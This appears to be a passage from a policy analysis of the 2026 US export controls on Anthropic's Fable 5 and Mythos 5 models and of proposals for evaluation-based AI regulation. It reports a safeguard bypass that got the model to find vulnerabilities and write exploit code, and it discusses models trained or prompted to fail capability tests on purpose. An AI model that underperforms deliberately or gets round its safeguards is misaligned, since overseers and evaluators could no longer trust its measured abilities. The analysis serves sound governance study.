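- **Section 744.22(b) of the EAR.** BIS can use this rule to require a licence for specific transactions if it sees too great a risk that someone will divert the item to the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, or use it to support their work. It can apply to any item subject to the EAR.

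Both grounds assume that letting a foreigner use a model counts as an export, which is doubtful given BIS's earlier opinions on cloud computing.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it objects to the scope of the order, which used a rule about military intelligence in China, Russia and certain other countries to require a licence for a Canadian accountant, a British hospital and an Indian engineer on Anthropic's staff. The firm calls this use of the rule unprecedented.

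The government could reasonably argue that the rule should cover more countries to prevent diversion, because online accounts are easy to divert. A Russian intelligence officer could use a server in Toronto and someone else's identity, so blocking customers in Russia would achieve little. But the officer could pose as an American just as easily, and the letter did not restrict American users. The argument is also weak for Anthropic's own foreign employees, because the company knew who they were.

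Section 4817 fits a worldwide control better because it sets a minimum group of countries that a control must cover but no maximum. But the models may not have qualified as a technology that the section allows BIS to control. Congress meant interim controls to apply until a regulation was ready, but when Lutnick sent the letter, no proposed rule described what a controlled model was.

### What one successful bypass showed

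The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic and the government drew very different conclusions from this.

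David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. Rozenshtein reports that Sacks described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had used export controls only after it refused. Anthropic considered the finding minor, and said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

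Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Anthropic's much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

These results resemble evidence of foreign availability. If an attacker can get the same help from Kimi K2.7, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners does little to prevent that attack. The results also suggest that the tasks were easy, and tasks that every model can complete cannot measure how much more the strongest model could do.

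Officials had reason to worry that the bypass might also work on harder tasks. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. If the bypass had given users those abilities, it would have been serious however simple the flaws in Amazon's report were. Anthropic said the bypass did not do this, and only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked as a precaution.

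Testers could have checked this by running Fable 5 on difficult hacking tasks with the bypass in use and comparing its score with those of Mythos 5 and weaker models. A score close to Mythos 5's would have supported the government's position, and one close to the weaker models' would have supported Anthropic's. Anthropic's account does not include such a comparison, and the government has not published its own assessment.

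Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned that narrower bypasses were likely, and argued that recalling a model over one such bypass would halt new releases across the industry.

That argument is convincing if the government required that no bypass exist, since no developer can meet that standard. Officials could have had a narrower standard in mind, under which a bypass matters more when the model behind the safeguards is unusually dangerous, but they did not publish either standard. Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses.

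### How the controls ended

Anthropic and the government held talks on Monday 15 June. CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director took part, and Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France. According to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, the Commerce Department was willing to let Fable 5 return if Anthropic resolved the department's concerns, but the two sides still disagreed about whether those concerns were valid.

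Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. This figure does not show how well the safeguards resist other techniques. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The failure of the old safeguards had led to the order, but Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

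On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed organisations named in an annex to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The controls on Fable 5 remained in place.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes parts of this letter. Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". He called the two products "Covered Models", but this was not a designation under the executive order, which gave officials until early August to set the threshold for a covered frontier model.

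Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. In a statement quoted by Fox Business, Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. He also wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the decision followed commitments from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security problems proactively.

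Anthropic also published commitments to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, promptly report serious bypasses, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation. The controls ended after the technical fix and these commitments, but other developers could not tell from the published record which had been necessary.

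### The Legion lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers challenged the order while it was still in force. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, asking a judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its authority under ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

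The case could have tested whether BIS may treat access to a model as an export, and whether a rule about military intelligence can support a worldwide control. But the government withdrew the order a week after Legion filed its complaint. The withdrawal restored the access Legion had sued for and left no restriction for a judge to vacate.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day as Lutnick's second letter. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch.

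OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch. Adam Conner, vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, cites this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* as evidence that companies now need the government's approval in practice.

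OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate, such as keeping good relations with a large customer. But it had also just seen the government force a competitor to shut down two models.

At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. His answer is strong evidence for Conner's view, because he presented a licence requirement as a possible consequence of staying out of a voluntary programme.

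### Who assessed the models

At the same hearing, Kessler confirmed that the order against Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review, and said that it did not need one. BIS can send an "is informed" letter without formal approval from the departments that review licence applications. An application to export one shipment may therefore get a wider review than a letter that stops all foreign access to a product.

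Kessler declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, as the Wall Street Journal had reported. He told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, was responsible for such assessments.

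Outsiders have little chance of checking CAISI's work on the most advanced American models. In June the administration reportedly told a body affiliated with the Commerce Department, evidently CAISI, to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In July CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which describe the tasks, budgets and scores. Kessler gave no such details for the assessment behind the Anthropic order.

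Members of both parties criticised how BIS had acted. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

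### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not release the document, the metrics or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The NSA is taking a key role in the testing. Its deputy director did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

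The NSA wants to see all models partly because officials can't find out which ones exceed the order's threshold without testing some that turn out to be below it.

The table compares this process with the two kinds of export control that BIS can impose.

| | List entry | "Is informed" letter | Covered frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | BIS, usually after consulting other agencies | BIS or the Commerce Secretary | The director of the NSA |
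| Basis | Published description, often with control parameters | Officials' judgement of a risk | Classified cyber benchmark |
| Who can see the criterion | Anyone | The company, as far as the letter explains it | Officials, who may share assessments with developers |
| Formal effect | Licence needed for certain exports | Licence needed for the transactions in the letter | Developer may offer the government early access |

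Unlike a chip designer applying 3A090, an AI developer cannot calculate the outcome in advance. It can run its own hacking tests, but it cannot know from public information whether the NSA would reach the same result or where the threshold lies, so it has to ask. The framework lets it ask before release, which gives it some warning, but the answer may come after it has paid for most of the training.

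Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued several agencies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. Hale (2026) reported the suit on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. By mid-September, the White House science office had produced 132 pages. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, officials had redacted nearly everything of substance, leaving little more than the names of two people involved in the discussions.

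Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement later in September, but the National Cyber Director's office then told the non-profit in a letter that the administration would not produce key documents. The Information reported on the letter around the beginning of November in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No text of the framework had become public by 5 December.

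### The case for speed and secrecy

The government's best argument for using a letter is that a list entry would have taken too long. BIS took eleven months to close the gap in its rules that had let NVIDIA export the A800, but it restricted Fable 5 three days after the model's launch. Quick action also works well for a model that runs on its developer's computers, because switching it off cuts off every user at once. If officials are wrong, the developer can switch it back on, as Anthropic did after less than three weeks.

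Some secrecy is also easy to defend. If the NSA published its benchmark tasks, developers might train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the scores less reliable. The tasks could show foreign intelligence services which kinds of attack worry the United States most. In the Anthropic case, publishing the details of the bypass before the company had fixed it would have helped others use it.

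Some critics accept part of this. Conner writes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

The critics mainly worry about what officials can do when nobody else knows the standard. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS. Conner imagines an administration that makes its own party a trusted partner before an election and refuses the other party the same access.

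Anthropic's relations with the government give this worry some basis. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and Anthropic was challenging the designation in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, welcomed the action against Anthropic. Amazon's finding gave officials a separate reason to act, so these facts don't prove that the letter was retaliation. But a published threshold would have let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic like its competitors.

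Critics also doubt that such controls work. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, accepts that export controls on a Mythos-class model could be justifiable but calls the chip controls "a cautionary tale". It reports that Chinese open models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, grew from less than 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. These figures show that many foreign customers who lose access to an American model have alternatives for ordinary work. But they reflect customers' choices on one service, often made partly on price, and don't measure how good the models are at hacking. In July, Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models on cyber tasks.

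The argument for secrecy is much stronger for the benchmark than for the framework's rules. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The government could answer at least the last two questions without revealing any test tasks.

The question about foreign governments affects safety testing. Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but under the letter of 12 June Anthropic would have needed a licence to let AISI's foreign staff continue. If the framework contains a similar restriction, American developers that follow it will have to release their models without those tests.

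## Whether an evaluation result can define a controlled item

The NSA uses a test of hacking ability to decide which models are covered frontier models, but only officials can see the test. An entry on the Commerce Control List would have to give companies a rule that they can apply themselves. A sceptic could argue that nobody can write such an entry for a general-purpose model:

1. A listed item needs a specification that an exporter can apply before shipping.
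2. A general-purpose model's dangerous abilities depend on elicitation and safeguards.
3. So no fixed property of the model settles whether it belongs on the list.
4. So control lists cannot handle such models.

### Testing the premises

Exporters need to know whether an item is listed before they ship it, because exporting a listed item without a licence can be a crime. A company can already ask BIS to classify a product, and a developer could similarly have a laboratory test its model before exporting it. Unlike a chip designer, however, the developer would learn whether its product is listed only after making it.

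The premise about elicitation and safeguards is also true. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) contrasts AI models with drugs, because scientists can test a compound with a known formula, while a model's weights behave differently depending on further training, use and connected systems. The article still considers hacking suitable for a legal threshold, because a model either exploits a vulnerability or it doesn't. A single attempt is therefore easy to score, but officials must still decide how many attempts to allow and which tools to provide, and those choices can double a model's score.

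A model does have a fixed property to measure, contrary to the argument's conclusion. A lathe's repeatability also depends on how the tester measures it, so the machine-tool standard fixes the test conditions. When the tasks, tools and token limit are fixed, a model's success rate is just as much a property of its weights, and testers can estimate it more precisely by running more trials. But someone may later find prompts that raise that rate, and evaluators do not yet have a score that is as hard to improve after delivery as a lathe's repeatability.

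Developers can also train for a fixed test. They usually want high benchmark scores, but a developer that wants to avoid a licence requirement needs a low one. If it knew the tasks, it could train its model to fail them but still be able to break into similar systems. Leaked tasks can also cause the opposite error, because a model that has memorised the solutions may score higher than its abilities justify. Keeping the whole test secret avoids both problems, but then developers cannot classify their own models.

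A compromise is to publish the method and some sample tasks but keep the real tasks secret. The developer could use the samples to estimate its score before asking for an official test. The real tasks could still leak, because testers normally send them to a closed model on the developer's computers, where the developer can record them. To prevent this, testers would have to run the weights on their own machines or use each task only once. With the weights, they could also check whether the model was failing on purpose by training it briefly on similar tasks. If its score rose sharply after little training, it probably had the ability already.

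### A specimen entry

An entry based on such a test might cover "unpublished weights of a model that completes at least half of the tasks in the prescribed test". The technical notes would have to define the test. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Technical note | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task set | An approved laboratory draws 100 tasks at random from a large secret pool. In each task the model must break into a computer system, which would take an expert at least eight hours. BIS publishes a description of the pool and 50 sample tasks. |
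| Safeguards | The developer turns off all filters and supplies a version of the model that does not refuse the tasks. |
| Tools | The model works in the latest scaffold that BIS has published. |
| Budget | The model gets five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens each. It learns whether it has succeeded, but not how close it came. |
| Pass mark | The mark is 50%. A task counts as complete if any of the five attempts succeeds. |
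| Error allowance | The entry covers weights that complete 60 or more of the 100 tasks and excludes those that complete 40 or fewer. For results in between, the laboratory draws another 300 tasks, and the entry covers weights that complete at least 200 of the 400. |
| Retest | A result lasts six months. It lapses sooner if the developer trains the weights further or BIS publishes a new scaffold. |
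| Foreign availability | The entry does not cover weights that score less than 10 percentage points above the best published weights in the same test. |

The error allowance is necessary because a score based on 100 tasks has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. With the extra tasks, a model that could complete 45% of the pool would be listed about one time in 40, and a model that could complete 55% would be missed slightly less often than that. A model at exactly 50% would still have close to an even chance of being listed, as would a model exactly at any other pass mark.

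Running the test would be cheap, at around $5,000 for 100 tasks or $20,000 for 400, based on AISI's average of about $10 per attempt. Writing enough tasks would be much harder. AISI's study of time horizons had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and testing a single model under this entry could use hundreds.

Other proposals have similar gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint for a federal AI framework and found that the blueprint's evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits relied on methods "that do not yet exist". The specimen entry therefore shows that an agency could write a usable definition, but nobody could apply it properly until someone had built the test.

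### Three models under the entry

If a closed model completes 70 of the 100 tasks and the best published model completes 40, the entry covers the closed model's weights. The developer then needs a licence to send them to a data centre in Ireland, unless an exception applies. The entry would probably not cover API access.

Suppose another company trains a model that also completes 70 tasks, and plans to release the weights. Before the release, the entry requires it to get a licence to send them to a single research partner in Brazil. But if it posts them for anyone to download, they fall outside the EAR and nobody needs a licence.

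The release also means the entry no longer covers the closed model, because that model is no longer 10 points better than the best published weights. That makes sense if buyers can get the same ability for free. Unlike the 2025 control on weights, the specimen compares both models by the same test, so it would still cover a closed model that scored 85.

The last model is closed and completes only 35 tasks in January. Its developer legally sends a copy to Ireland. In July BIS publishes a better scaffold, and the same weights complete 65 tasks. From then on, the developer needs a licence to send them to Japan, although it has not changed the file. Anyone can use the new scaffold with the copy already in Ireland.

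This could easily happen, since better handling of long runs roughly doubled one open model's score on hacking tasks in 2026. BIS could keep the January scaffold permanently, which would give exporters certainty, but then the entry would miss an ability that anyone with the weights could bring out. It could instead update the scaffold on fixed dates, perhaps twice a year, so developers would at least know when a classification might change.

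The sceptical argument is therefore overstated for closed weights, because a test can give a definite answer that holds for a few months. It is much more convincing for published weights, because a licence requirement no longer limits who can have them, even though testers can score a published model more easily than a closed one.

### Whether foreign buyers already have the ability

On 18 June, four members of Congress asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the ability that worried his department, and whether it had tested all models by the same standard (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The choice of test matters because foreign availability can look complete on easy tasks, such as those in Amazon's report, but barely exist on hard ones.

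Epoch AI estimates from general benchmarks that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If the gap were the same for hacking, a one-year control would last three times as long as the advantage it protected. Wassenaar's 2025 changes took 20 months to reach the EU list, which would be five times as long as that advantage.

For hacking, the gap was larger in July 2026, when British and American testers found the open model Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models. K3 would therefore probably not have removed the leading closed models from the specimen entry. But that result is almost five months old, and a newer open model may have narrowed the gap. BIS would have to test important open models soon after their release, or closed developers would need licences for abilities that were already freely available.

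A short advantage can still justify a control. Four months could give software companies time to fix flaws that the closed model had found, before attackers had a similar model. But defenders would need access to the model during that time, so an order that cut them off would undermine this benefit.

### Options under existing export law

BIS could start with a temporary entry in the 0Y521 series, as it did for geospatial software. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical parameters that concern it across AI models, it could publish them in this series so that all developers know the thresholds. The one-year limit suits a test that will soon be out of date, and BIS would not have to wait for other countries to agree. But BIS would have to publish a criterion, which the government has so far avoided doing, and include a performance threshold, which the geospatial entry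 lacked.

Another option is to use training compute first and a test second. BIS could presume that closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more need a licence, but exempt those that score below the mark. The EU's AI Act contains a similar rebuttable presumption. Most companies would never have to take the test. But a dangerous model trained efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold would never be tested.

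End-use controls do not require a definition of a dangerous model. For example, BIS could prohibit exports of any model's weights to foreign military intelligence services without testing the model. It already uses this kind of control for remote computing, and the intrusion software entries also depend heavily on the user and the purpose.

But BIS still needs a way to decide which models deserve more attention. If it does this by sending letters to individual companies, developers cannot predict the result. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that such letters make the requirements more volatile and prone to short-term reversals. A general end-use rule is more predictable. It works best when a developer sends weights to a few known data centres, and worst when it has to cover millions of online accounts whose owners can lie about who they are.

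BIS could also attach conditions to licences, since a model with good safeguards can be less dangerous than its weights alone. It might let a developer send weights abroad if the recipient keeps them in a secure data centre, leaves the filters on and checks its customers. Evaluators would then have to test the safeguards as well, perhaps by giving experts a fixed number of hours to find a universal jailbreak. Fable 5 shows that this standard would be hard to set. The model had passed such tests before the government objected to a narrower bypass.

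### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could instead regulate advanced models through a separate law. The main bill is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise this threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods would normally be a reason to lower it.

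The largest developers would have to hire an "independent verification organization" (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. To qualify, an IVO would submit its planned benchmarks and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety measures were adequate. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce the findings, and would have to revoke the licence if, for example, the IVO's methods became obsolete.

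Fathom, which backs the bill, praises it for licensing competing verifiers instead of fixing one testing method in law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar case. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports an earlier draft, argues that the government needs private verifiers because "the tests don't exist yet". This is a good reason not to put a test like the specimen's into a statute. But two IVOs with different methods could reach different conclusions about the same developer, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

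The IVO also has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which is the bill's standard for adequate safety measures. A hacking score can inform that judgement, but it does not measure benefits or the damage an attacker would cause.

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model by emergency order if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds. These kinds include providing help with weapons that is not publicly available. The definition excludes information that people can already get in a similar form from sources other than foundation models. A developer therefore could not use this exclusion just because an open-weight model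 gives the same answers.

According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the process would have these steps:

- The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
- The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order.
- The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it only after making a new finding.
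- The developer can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington.

In the dispute over Fable 5, these rules would have required the Secretary to describe the dangerous circumstances, state the conditions for lifting the order and send a copy to Congress within three days. In a hearing, Anthropic could have seen all the information behind the order. But the Secretary would have had 30 days to decide after receiving Anthropic's request, and the actual restrictions lasted only 18 days. During that time, courts could have reviewed a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

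The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order, but only if the Secretary has already published methods that apply. A Secretary who published none could avoid the assessment. Congress could prevent this by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so BIS could no longer use a letter for that purpose. BIS could probably still impose export controls for another reason, such as keeping a model from Chinese military intelligence, and courts might then have to decide what its real reason was.

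LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Anthropic's draft

In June, two days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and wrote that the government should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The company later circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill's threshold for blocking a model is an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

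The casualty and damage figures are the same as in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is very different. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model. Evaluators would register with the department and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

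Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. This is a serious problem for any test that developers want their models to fail, because an evaluator who stops too early finds fewer dangerous abilities, which benefits the developer who hired them.

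Hashim also criticises the court procedure. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, argues that the power to halt a model needs a meaningful legal standard because it is open to abuse. He compares the procedure with urgent action on workplace or chemical hazards. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this defence at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and replies that mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo. He wants officials to be able to take a model down first and argue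 about it afterwards, with a quick challenge in court.

That is the stronger position for a closed model in a real emergency, because its developer can restore access later. The June order shows why the court challenge matters too, since officials never published their evidence for it. But requiring a judge's approval need not be slow. Mowshowitz notes that workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

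The draft's effect on export controls is less clear. Stanciuc reports that it would bar any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model, while Cimino says it would not replace export controls. If Cimino is right, BIS could still send a letter like the one in June. Anthropic has promised to revise the part that overrides state laws, and Cimino has said the company is open to discussing the threshold and the burden of proof.

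### Constitutional and administrative limits

Any licensing system for models also has to withstand challenges under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government censorship. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it happens. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to share his encryption software. A federal district court agreed that the software was speech, but an appeals court did not extend this reasoning to object code, which instructs a computer rather than a reader.

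Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably let the government require approval for model releases. Rules that made AI research classified would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

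On this view, an entry for unpublished weights is fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. If BIS extended the entry to published weights, it would be stopping people from publishing, and the case would look more like Bernstein's. Restrictions on evaluators' papers would be riskier still, because people read them to learn something. The First Amendment is therefore a bigger obstacle to controlling open models than closed ones, and open models are also the ones that export controls work least well on.

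An agency also needs authority from Congress, and under the major questions doctrine, courts expect that authority to be clear before the agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher believe a general system for approving models would need new legislation. ECRA already gives BIS power over exports of technology and software, so a list entry for weights has a firmer legal basis than a licence requirement for using a model over the internet.

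Mark and Scher also worry that agencies make rules too slowly for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has less of this problem than most. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) relies on section 1762(a) of ECRA to change BIS regulations without asking for comments first. But section 1758, which covers emerging technologies, requires a public comment period. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick asked whether his department had followed the section 1758 process before restricting Anthropic's models and, if not, why it believed it could skip that process.

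Section 1762 also exempts most BIS decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. To challenge a decision, a company mainly has to argue that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A claim that the agency misread a test result would be much harder to bring. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee disclosure and court review whenever officials restrict a model under any law, and to consider giving itself the power to override such decisions.

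Due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures, is a smaller obstacle. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. For an entry like the specimen, BIS could let the developer see its results, check that the laboratory followed the technical notes and ask for a second test with new tasks, all without publishing the tasks.

### What the proposals ask of evaluators

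The proposals depend on evaluators in different ways. The first four rows of the table describe what each option would need to work, and the last two describe the bills.

| Proposal | Independence | Repeatability | Stated uncertainty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary 0Y521 entry | Needs an approved laboratory, since developers want low scores | Essential, because the result decides the classification | An error allowance in the technical notes | Retest on new tasks |
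| Compute threshold with exemption | Also needs an approved laboratory | Essential near the pass mark | Proof that the true score is probably below the mark | New application with better evidence |
| End-use controls alone | Matters only if officials single out a model | Less important | Officials should state how sure they are | Request to BIS to change the restriction |
| Licence conditions | Needs outside testers for safeguards | Difficult, because testers differ in skill | Hours spent and bypasses found | Appeal within BIS |
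| FRONTIER Act | Licence requires independence from the AI industry | Under Secretary can order a new assessment | IVO must describe limits on its work | Hearing, then court |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators certify themselves, and pay cannot depend on results | No federal standards for evaluators | No federal standards for evaluators | Court decides before any block |

Evaluation results need to be most repeatable when they define a list entry, because a difference of a few points can decide whether a company needs a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO can weigh several imperfect tests together, so no single score has to be as exact. But the IVO's judgement is harder for another evaluator to reproduce and for the developer to predict.

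The FRONTIER Act also does not require IVOs to report a margin of error. The Under Secretary could add this to the minimum requirements for assessments, along with the number of attempts, the token budget and the exact version of the weights. Evaluators already record most of this information, so reporting it would take little effort, and a developer or judge would need it to tell a dangerous model from a lucky run.
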